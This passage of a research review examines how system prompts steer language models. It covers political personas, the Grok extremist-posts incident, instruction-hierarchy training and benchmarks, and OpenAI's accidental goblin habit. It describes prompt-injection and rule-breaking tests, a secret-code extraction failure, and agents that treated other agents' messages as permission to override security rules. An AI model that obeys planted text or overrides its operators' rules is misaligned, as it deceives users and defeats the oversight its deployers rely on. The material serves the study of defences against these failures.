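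Neither audit compared a persona with deliberate political training, but Sakhawat and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with general post-training. They tested two Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. One of their questionnaires, 8Values, was also used by Bućan and colleagues. On the same two scales, instruction tuning moved the 8-billion-parameter model by 27 points and the 70-billion-parameter model by 15, while the radical personas moved the commercial models by 26 to 52 on average. The models differ, and instruction tuning is not usually meant to change political answers, but the comparison suggests that a persona written to change them can move them more than general post-training does incidentally.

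### System prompts that did little

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about system prompts. They asked 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and compared each model's answers after left-wing and right-wing prompting. They tried three methods:

1. A one-line system prompt, such as "Answer based on a left ideology".
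2. The same line followed by positions on nine topics, including gun control, immigration and healthcare.
3. Four political questions in the user prompt, already answered from the left or the right.

The two kinds of system prompt had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1. The worked examples shifted the answers substantially, mainly on economic freedom, and the shifts grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

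These system prompts had much less effect than those of Bućan and colleagues. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the nine positions come to about 100 words, which is within the range of the personas. The content differs more, because a persona describes a general outlook on the same scale that the questionnaire measures, whereas a position on gun control gives little guidance on whether the state should subsidise art. The user prompt also put four non-political examples with random answers between the system prompt and the question. In the third method, political examples replaced these, so the political text was next to the question and in the same format.

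The scoring could also hide some movement. A five-point scale records a change from "neutral" to "strongly agree", and Bućan and colleagues' models chose "neutral" for 38% of questions when they had no persona. A count of yes-or-no answers misses any change that doesn't switch the answer between yes and no. However, Bianchi and colleagues found that system prompts also had only weak effects on the average probability of "yes", so scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

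Most of the models tested were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Size does not reliably predict how far a prompt will shift a model's political answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with at least 70 billion parameters expressed a wider range of political positions under personas than smaller ones did. But Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters shifted markedly after a one-line system prompt, as did GPT-5 mini and nano, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly shifted in English even with nine worked examples.

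The advantage of worked examples is also less certain than it appears. Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the answer against freedom. A model that had adopted a left-wing or right-wing position should then have reversed its answers. In most models the answers shifted the wrong way, which suggests that the examples had changed how the models answered this kind of question without giving them a consistent ideology. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models passed the check, the same models that the one-line system prompts had moved.

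### Grok in July 2025

System prompts can also change political output outside questionnaires. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", The Decoder reported.

An update late on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions to Grok, according to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Some of these instructions, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to understand the tone and context of posts. xAI said the update made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including those with extremist views. After 16 hours the company disabled the chatbot on X, although people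 could still use it privately. It then removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new system prompt.

xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in the statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If that is right, a change of text was enough to make a widely used chatbot post extremist material within a day, with no new training. This is useful evidence that such a thing can happen. xAI had also blamed a prompt for an earlier incident, in February 2025, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that a co-founder attributed the change to an employee acting without approval.

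The July incident isn't enough to determine how much of the behaviour came from the old instructions. A few days earlier, according to PolitiFact, xAI had also told Grok in its public system prompt to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The posts Grok was answering were also part of its context. The model's training was part of the cause too, even if it hadn't changed, because a model with firmer safety training might have ignored the same instructions. A controlled test would give Grok the same posts with and without the old instructions, and give another company's model the same instructions and posts. News reports concentrate on the worst replies, so they can't be used to estimate what share of Grok's output changed. And xAI, which gave the explanation, had an obvious interest in blaming code that it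 could delete.

### From questionnaires to use

Even without a persona, a questionnaire gives the model clues about who is asking, so the answers aren't a neutral baseline. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 most partisan questions from a set of US opinion surveys. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of questions. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered this share to 14% to 43%, and the equivalent sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85% to 93%.

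When asked which answer the unnamed asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models usually lean left partly because they adapt to an assumed asker. That is plausible, but a model that already favours an answer may attribute that preference to the asker. The shift to the left was smaller also partly because the share of Democratic-leaning answers was already above 70%, which left less room for it to rise.

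Some of what questionnaires measure carries over to longer conversations. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through role-played political dilemmas in four stages. Judge models rated their commitment to their positions at 4.47 out of 5, compared with 3.08 when the models were asked directly. Yet no model's overall political leaning moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the last.

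The questionnaires predicted little about how models behaved on other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles and found no significant relationship between questionnaire scores and rating errors. With only 26 models, they could have missed a moderate relationship.

A model's apparent political leaning can depend heavily on the test setting. The research studio Convovo asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US election races in 2026. Through the developer interface, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to answer. In a smaller test of 30 races without web search, GPT still chose 24 Democrats, but Grok made no choice in 27 races and chose Democrats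 in the other three. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* adds that each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Grok's Republican choices therefore seem to have depended heavily on what it found online, and perhaps on hidden instructions.

OpenAI says that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show any detectable political bias, a figure quoted in Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. OpenAI measured this itself, but the figure is compatible with the 97%, since few users are likely to demand the name of a candidate. A questionnaire answer shows how a model responds to one combination of prompt, apparent asker and answer format. To learn how a chatbot will handle politics in use, a deployer has to test it with its actual system prompt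 and search tools, on the questions its users ask.

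## System prompt against user messages, in direct conflict and over long conversations

In the political audits, nobody in the conversation argued against the persona, but in ordinary use, users often make requests that conflict with the system prompt. For example, a car dealer may instruct a chatbot to discuss only cars, and a customer may then ask it for help with homework. A system prompt's authority comes largely from training, so some developers teach models the instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text from web pages, documents and tools.

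### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from OpenAI that separates lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones from those that don't. If a customer asks a dealer's chatbot to answer in Spanish, the instruction is compatible and the model should follow it. If the customer tells it to become a gardening helper, the instruction is incompatible and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed. Unrelated requests, such as homework help, also count as incompatible.

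Each kind of instruction needs its own training examples:

1. For compatible instructions, a language model wrote a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. The team spread the parts across the system and user messages. The training target was the answer the model would give if the whole request stood in the system message.
2. For incompatible instructions, a language model wrote a system message containing a rule and a user message intended to break it. The target was the answer the model would have given without seeing the offending instruction, or one that a checker had confirmed kept the rule. Where neither was possible, the target was a refusal.

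For closed tasks such as translation, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction inside the text as incompatible, since the model should translate it rather than obey it. To get the target answers, they added a system message telling the model to do this, discarded the cases where it failed, and removed the message before training. Maiya and colleagues trained characters into models in much the same way.

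The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained the same way without them. Resistance to incompatible instructions rose on every main test, by up to 63%. It rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the team had left out of the training.

Writing the hierarchy into the system prompt, with a numbered priority for each source, was much less effective than training, although in some tests combining the two did best. The prompt alone was at a disadvantage because nobody had trained the model to treat it as authoritative.

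A model that never obeyed users would pass every conflict test but be useless. Wallace and colleagues therefore measured how often their model complied with harmless requests. The model complied nearly as often as the comparison model on most tests, but less often on two sets of harmless requests that they had designed to resemble attacks.

Hierarchy training uses deliberate conflicts, so its success should depend on which ones it covers. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, looked for gaps in two newer training sets, OpenAI's IH-Challenge and NVIDIA's HieraSuite. They divide a task into goals, which state what to do, and constraints, which restrict how to do it. Neither set contained conflicts between two goals, so they built 9,544. In one, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside a pair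 of tags, and the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right answer puts the user's sentence inside the tags without acting on it. They used short programs to compute the right and wrong answers for every example, then trained the model with DPO to prefer the right one.

They measured conflict resistance, which is a model's performance on a task with a conflict divided by its performance on the same task without one. On four benchmarks with conflicts unlike those in the training, average conflict resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Average accuracy on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. Training on part of NVIDIA's set plus the new examples also beat training on that part alone, by 18.0 and 10.5 points. But the combined set was two and a half times as large, so some of this gain may come from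 the amount of data rather than its type.

A few resistance rates exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues regard this as over-defence and recommend mixing in examples without conflicts. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained model.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reason about which instruction ranks higher before it answers. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports that this training improved performance by about 20 percentage points when instructions conflicted.

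### At least ten sentences, or fewer than five

In its 2024 Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI says that developer messages should take precedence over user messages. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) devised the simplest conflicts they could to test whether models follow this rule.

They combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible demands, such as English against French, capitals against lower case, and at least ten sentences against fewer than five. The system message contained one demand. The user message contained the task and the opposite demand. Each demand took each place equally often, giving 1,200 cases, and a program checked the replies. These are the percentages for the shorter of two versions of the prompts:

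| Model | Obeyed a single demand, no conflict | Obeyed the system's demand in a conflict | The same, with "You must always follow this constraint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

If the source of a demand made no difference, a model would follow the system prompt's demand a little under half the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were close to that rate. The other four models clearly followed the user's demand more often than the system prompt's. For Claude, the published figures imply that about 66% of replies met only the user's demand and about 14% met neither.

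One possible reason is that the user's demand stood next to the task, but when Geng and colleagues repeated the task in the system message, obedience to the system's demand fell in five of the six models. The models may also have treated the user's wish as a reasonable adjustment, since a shorter blog post harms nobody. OpenAI's document rules out that explanation for its models, and the emphatic wording in the last column makes it less plausible for the others.

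Models also had favourite demands, whichever side stated them. To measure this, Geng and colleagues put both demands in the user's message and calculated

bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of replies that met each demand. All six models preferred lower case to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and leaving out specified keywords to including them. On length in words they disagreed: Qwen strongly preferred fewer than 50 and Llama 3.1 8B more than 300.

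Such a preference adds to the log-odds of one demand, whichever message contains it. Suppose that a model with both demands in one message chooses the longer text in 80% of cases, which is a bias of 0.6 and log-odds of 1.4. Suppose also that placing a demand in the system prompt adds 1 to its log-odds. The model then follows the system prompt in 92% of cases if it contains the demand for the longer text, but in only 40% if it contains the demand for the shorter one. A deployer who tested only demands for longer text would wrongly conclude that the model reliably follows the system prompt.

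The models could follow a priority that was stated explicitly, but they did not reliably infer one from the system and user roles. Geng and colleagues labelled the two conflicting demands "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated in the system message which took priority. GPT-4o then followed the preferred demand in 71.4% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 75.8%. Putting the same guidance in the user's message worked slightly better. This remedy is impractical in a real product because the developer cannot label a demand that the user has yet to write.

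The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on four kinds of conflict and tested it on the remaining two, but the gains were inconsistent. Chen and colleagues had far more success with a similar method, though they also used newer models and much more varied examples.

### Chief executives, experts and majorities

In the final version of the paper, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether models respect social rank more than the system role. They put both demands in a single user message and attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, to a *Nature* article and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority. They then counted how often the demand with higher status prevailed, as a percentage of the replies that met exactly one demand:

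| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

For each model, every social figure is higher than the system figure, and Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies influence models more than the system role does. They suggest that models learn these hierarchies from pretraining text, where bosses and experts appear often, while the system role appears only in post-training, which uses far less data.

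The table supports a narrower conclusion. The researchers varied both the order of the demands and which one had the higher status, so a model that ignored the labels should score about 50%. Qwen barely responded to the chief executive label, and Claude sided with the intern and the blog more often than not. Only the majority label had a clear effect in all three models. The experiment also never set a chief executive in the user's message against the system prompt, so it does not show which one the models would follow. Nobody tested the models before post-training, which would be the obvious way to check where the preference comes from.

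Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters medical questions with hints at wrong answers, and attributed the hints to people of differing expertise. The more authority the source seemed to have, the more the models deferred to it. A user who claims to be a doctor may therefore sway a model on a question of fact, even when no instruction is involved.

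### Scores in 2026

The models in *Control Illusion* date from 2024. In July 2026, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, published results for 32 newer model configurations. The three researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company. Their system prompts contain rules about topics, format, accuracy, confidential information and the use of tools, and the user then asks for something that breaks the rule. Other scenarios set the user's request against an instruction hidden in text that a tool returns. There are 2,323 conflicts in total, and each model attempted all of them five times. These are some of the percentages of conflicts in which the higher-ranking side prevailed:

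| Model | System over user, all conflicts | System over user, plain rule | System over user, reinforced rule | User over tool, all conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.5 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 33.1 | 70.6 | 5.4 |
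| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 69.6 |

Models follow the system prompt far more often here than in *Control Illusion*. Newer training probably explains part of this, but the tests also differ. The developer's intent is clearer when a system prompt forbids a word and the user then asks for it than when two requests about length contradict each other.

The middle columns show how much the wording of a rule matters. The reinforced version, which closes loopholes and tells the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised average compliance by 15 points on the same 99 underlying scenarios. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, and the average fell back to 85.0%, with DeepSeek dropping to 41.1%. Replies that kept the rule but omitted the prescribed refusal counted as failures, so models may not have broken the original rule more often.

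Models can have a high average compliance rate and still often break particular kinds of rules. They kept to permitted topics and opinions in 93.8% of conflicts, but obeyed a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2%. When the rule banned one particular tool, they obeyed it in 89.5%. A deployer who wants to prevent all tool use should therefore remove the model's access to the tools instead of telling it not to use them.

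The last column concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read. Grok 4.20 resisted users well but planted text badly. Across all 32 configurations, resistance also depended on what the planted text asked for. Models ignored it in 94.0% of the cases that called for closing other customers' support tickets, but in only 45.9% of those that called for a reply in another language. This pattern is fairly reassuring, because wrong actions are usually worse than wrong formatting. But in more than half of cases, planted text also led models to misreport what a source contained, which could mislead a user without any visible action.

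Telling a model never to obey tool text would not solve the problem, because the same text can be information or an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email from outside a company asking when a product will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the model only has to report the question. If the user wants the model to answer new emails, the question becomes a request, and answering it would break a system rule against sharing project details. Messages between agents raise the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues recount that in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, some of the agents took messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

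### Three ways to fail

A benchmark score shows that a model obeyed the wrong instruction but not why. Kariyappa and Suh studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, and sorted each failure by the earliest step that went wrong:

1. The model misses an instruction, so that its reasoning leaves out or misstates the higher-ranking demand.
2. The model notes both demands but ranks them wrongly, or does not see that they conflict.
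3. The model reaches the right decision in its reasoning and then writes an answer that violates it.

Researchers took conflicts from an existing benchmark and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system instruction and the user's conflicting message. Another model read the reasoning and classified the failures.

No single type of failure was the most common overall. When Qwen3.6-35B failed on formatting rules, it mostly gave the wrong instruction priority if the conflict was immediate, but it increasingly missed the system instruction altogether as the conversation grew. Gemma 4 31B failed less often, but also shifted towards missing the instruction. On security rules, such as keeping an access code secret, the length of the conversation mattered less. Qwen still failed mostly by giving the wrong instruction priority, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly by choosing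 the right instruction and then not following it in its answer.

In one such case, the system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction never to reveal it. The user asked the model to restate its instructions in a different form. The model's reasoning included the rule that the code must not appear, but the restatement contained the code. The model had apparently restated the rule along with the other instructions instead of applying it to the restatement.

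These diagnoses assume that the written reasoning is a fair record of how the model reached its answer. Kariyappa and Suh treat this reasoning as evidence, not proof. For example, a model might have considered an instruction without mentioning it, and they would then have classed a wrong ranking as a missed instruction.

### Repairs that leave the weights alone

Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma 4 31B in the system prompt to answer only in English, and later a user asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. But when they asked the same model whether the user's message conflicted with an earlier instruction, or whether a finished reply violated one, it was almost always right. This suggested a common approach to failures that would otherwise be expected to need different repairs.

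They turned these questions into two monitors, both of which use the model itself. The first checks the incoming message while the model drafts its reply. If it finds a conflict, it discards the draft and inserts a warning. This adds little delay to ordinary conversations, but it cannot catch a model that makes the right decision and then fails to follow it in its answer. The second monitor reads the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. This can catch all three failures but adds a step to every reply.

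On formatting rules, the better monitor cut violations by 81% to 99% across three models. It cut GPT-5.3's failures by 86% against fixed attacks, but by only 45% when the attacker adapted to the defence. If 10% of attacks had succeeded before, these reductions would lower the success rate to 1.4% and 5.5%. Both monitors are additional prompts, so their success is evidence that prompting can control behaviour. A model that fails to apply a rule from far back in its context while doing something else can often apply it when its only task is to check that rule.

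Models' activations also show a gap between noticing a conflict and resolving it. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to predict whether it would obey the system prompt, the user or neither, and found that this information appears early in processing. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), similar classifiers identified the winning side with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.97 on three models.

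Steering along such directions has not worked well. Zeng's vectors strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, whether it came from the system or the user. According to *Who is In Charge?*, random vectors also increased compliance, so the effect may have had little to do with authority. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a direction that separated the outcomes especially well had almost no effect when used for steering. The sparse autoencoder directions in AxBench had a similar weakness.

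Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, had more success by adjusting how much each passage contributes. In an attention layer, every token has a value vector, and the output is the sum of these vectors weighted by attention. Their method, V-Steer, multiplies the value vectors of the system's instruction by a number above 1 and those of the user's conflicting instruction by a number below 1. It does this only in the parts of the network where the user's instruction influences the first word of the reply more than the system's does.

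For example, suppose the system's instruction gets 0.2 of the attention and pushes towards English with a value of +1, while the user's gets 0.6 and pushes towards French with a value of −1. The sum is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which favours French. If V-Steer doubles the first value and cuts the second to a quarter, the sum becomes 0.4 − 0.15 = +0.25, which favours English. The attention weights stay the same, so the contributions of all other tokens at that layer don't change.

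Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on the conflicts from *Control Illusion*. It raised the rate at which models obeyed the system prompt's demand from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 14.2% to 83.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. The same models obeyed a single demand about as often when there was no conflict, so V-Steer removed most of the drop in obedience that the conflict caused. The emphatic sentence in the system prompt had raised the rates only to between 10.8% and 31.7%.

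However, V-Steer has to be told which passages conflict and which should win. This is easy in a test with two one-line demands but harder in a long conversation. The method also favours whichever side the operator's code selects, rather than making the model respect the system role as such. When Zeng and colleagues reversed its settings to favour interns over chief executives, the chief executive's demand prevailed in as few as 7.8% of cases.

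### How conversations wear a system prompt down

Gemma lapsed into French after only eight ordinary exchanges. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) points to an explanation that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, attention decay, in which the system prompt's tokens receive a smaller share of the model's attention as a conversation grows.

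The system prompt's share of attention can shrink as a conversation grows because the attention weights at each position must add up to 1. If every token were equally relevant, a system prompt of 200 tokens would get 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2% in a context of 10,000. Real models attend selectively, so the decline need not be that steep. But as the context grows, an instruction must be more and more relevant compared with the other tokens to keep the same influence. Li and colleagues proposed changing the attention mechanism to give the system prompt more weight, which requires access to the model's internals.

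A deployer without that access can try repeating the system prompt. Chang and colleagues tested this in a setting far from ordinary chat, where three models played five rounds of a social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma, talking before each decision. They measured one player's traits before and after the game with sets of yes-or-no questions. In some games all three players had the same neutral prompt, and in others one of the opponents had instructions to lie and win at any cost. The table gives the change in agreeableness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

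| Model | All players neutral | One malicious opponent | System prompt repeated every turn | Repeated with trait statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Playing the game made two of the models less agreeable, and a malicious opponent made this worse. Repeating the system prompt didn't stop the drift, and increased it in three of the four models. Antisocial traits showed a similar pattern. Llama's score for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, rose by 0.36 with a malicious opponent and by 0.45 with the prompt repeated.

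Chang and colleagues explain that a model's behaviour includes many traits that its system prompt never mentions, so repeating the prompt cannot protect them. The prompt's wording suggests a more specific reason, since it begins "You are a competitive game player" and contains nothing about kindness or honesty. The model may have become less agreeable because repeating the prompt before every move strengthened its emphasis on competition, as intended.

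The experiment is therefore weak evidence against repeating a system prompt that states the behaviour a deployer wants to keep. A direct test would measure the traits of a player whose prompt asks for cooperation and honesty, with and without repeating that prompt. Such players took part in some of the games, but Chang and colleagues reported trait changes only for the neutral player.

Their own remedy adds statements of the traits the model showed strongly at the start, such as that it is important to treat people with kindness. This kept agreeableness near or above its starting level in all four models. But the statements came from the same collection as the test questions, so a model could score well by agreeing with sentences similar to those it had just read. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model's answers about itself can change while its choices in a game barely do, and the trait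 scores alone cannot rule that out here.

In these games, the models drifted away from traits that came mostly from training rather than the prompt. Work on the "Assistant Axis", from January 2026, treats the trained assistant persona as a direction in activation space and prevents this kind of drift by limiting how far the activations can move away from it.

Unlike ordinary steering, such a limit acts only when needed. Let u be a direction of length 1 and c the activation's component along it. If c falls below a chosen floor τ, the limit adds (τ − c)·u, and otherwise it does nothing. With u = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (5, 1) stays the same, while (−1, 3) becomes (2, 3). Always adding 3u would correct the second activation too, but it would also move the first to (8, 1), although it had not drifted. The limit keeps a model near its trained persona, but it does not by itself restore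 an instruction the model has stopped following, such as the rule to answer in English.

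## OpenAI's goblins: a trained habit that a prompt had to suppress

In 2026 OpenAI had to write an instruction telling its models not to mention goblins, a habit its training had produced by accident. In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained the habit in on purpose before writing an instruction against it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional personality, and describes in unusual detail how training under one prompt changed behaviour under others.

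### A reward for being nerdy

ChatGPT users could choose from several personalities, including "Nerdy". The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI also rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for playing this personality well, so the prompt and the training encouraged the same behaviour.

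OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find this alarming. The words became more common still with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

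A prompt that asks for playful language could explain some of this difference. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with those words higher. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, but reinforcement learning can turn a small, consistent gap in reward into a large shift in behaviour, as the calculation of r/β showed.

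OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training went on, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

The same proportional increase can add very different numbers of goblins. Suppose 80 in 10,000 Nerdy replies mention a goblin, compared with 1 in 10,000 other replies. If training triples both rates, they rise to 240 and 3, and both increase by about 1.1 in log-odds. The additive account predicts this equal increase in log-odds if training raises the model's starting value and the Nerdy prompt adds its own fixed amount.

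The released models fit that account less well. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports OpenAI's figures for the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

Mentions rose about fortyfold under Nerdy and less than twofold by default. Both sets of figures can be right, because one follows samples through training and the other compares two finished models that differ in many ways. But the habit was evidently uneven across personalities. It was strongest under prompts that sound closest to the one OpenAI had rewarded, and absent under the businesslike ones.

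### How the goblins reached GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, so the Nerdy prompt was not the only cause.

OpenAI attributes the persistence partly to a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded replies contained goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of the model's replies then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words even more likely. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

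The loop is plausible, but OpenAI describes no experiment that separates its effect from that of the original reward. Such an experiment would require training a copy of the model without the goblin examples and counting the goblin mentions that remained.

To fix the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, they immediately noticed the goblins, and the company added an instruction to the developer message to suppress them.

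### An instruction of unknown strength

The software developer Willison (2026) published the wording of the ban, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's query. NDTV's *OpenAI's New AI Models Ordered To Never Talk About 'Goblins, Gremlins'* reports that the ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. cdr.cz's *Zákaz trollů, goblinů a holubů*, a Czech report, adds that the instructions for older models in the same file had no such ban, and that GPT-5.5 was also instructed to be playful and curious. The ban therefore had to counter a trained habit and, arguably, other parts of the same prompt.

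OpenAI did not publish the rate of goblin mentions in Codex with or without the instruction, so its account doesn't show how well the instruction worked. These rates would have been the most useful numbers in this case for comparing prompting with training, because they would show how much of an accidental habit a short, direct ban can remove from a leading commercial model.

The LessWrong post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried to fill the gap with about an hour of testing, asking GPT models short questions with and without the Codex prompt. These are the numbers of "goblin" answers out of ten:

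| Question | Model | No system prompt | Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourite word of the form g...n | GPT-5.2 | 8 | 0 |
| A favourite word of the form g...n | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0 |
| A creature starting with G | GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 |
| A creature starting with G | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 |
| Either question | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

The fall from eight to zero is unlikely to be chance, although any of the other 3,500 words could have caused it. The rise from zero to three could easily be noise with ten samples, and that question also told the model to ignore its system prompt, so it is only weak evidence that a ban reminds the model of what it forbids. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI wrote the ban for, mentioned no goblins in either condition, so the ban had nothing to suppress.

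The post treated these results as evidence that training from human feedback was not the cause. Soon afterwards, OpenAI attributed the habit to a training reward. The habit was mentioning goblins in metaphors, and a quiz with one-word answers gives a model no occasion to use a metaphor.

The habit was easy to find in longer conversations. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that Arena, a leaderboard where people compare anonymous models, confirmed that GPT-5.5 used words like "goblin" more often. Arena also noted that its own setup had no instruction against these words, since OpenAI's ban applied only to Codex.

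Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could have run a better test, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines deleted. They could have given the model the same few hundred coding tasks with and without those lines and counted the creatures it mentioned. The difference would have measured the instruction's effect with everything else held constant.

### Why training under one prompt can change the others

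Zhao and colleagues, whose small experiment on harmful requests was described earlier, used goblins as one of the test behaviours in their October 2026 study. They propose the Persona Hierarchy Model. They trace the default tendencies that persisted in that experiment to a default persona, the helpful assistant, which influences replies under every system prompt. On their account, if a training prompt keeps the language model close to this default persona, training changes the part that all personas share, and the new habit appears everywhere. If the prompt puts the language model in a very different persona, training mostly changes that persona and the habit stays there.

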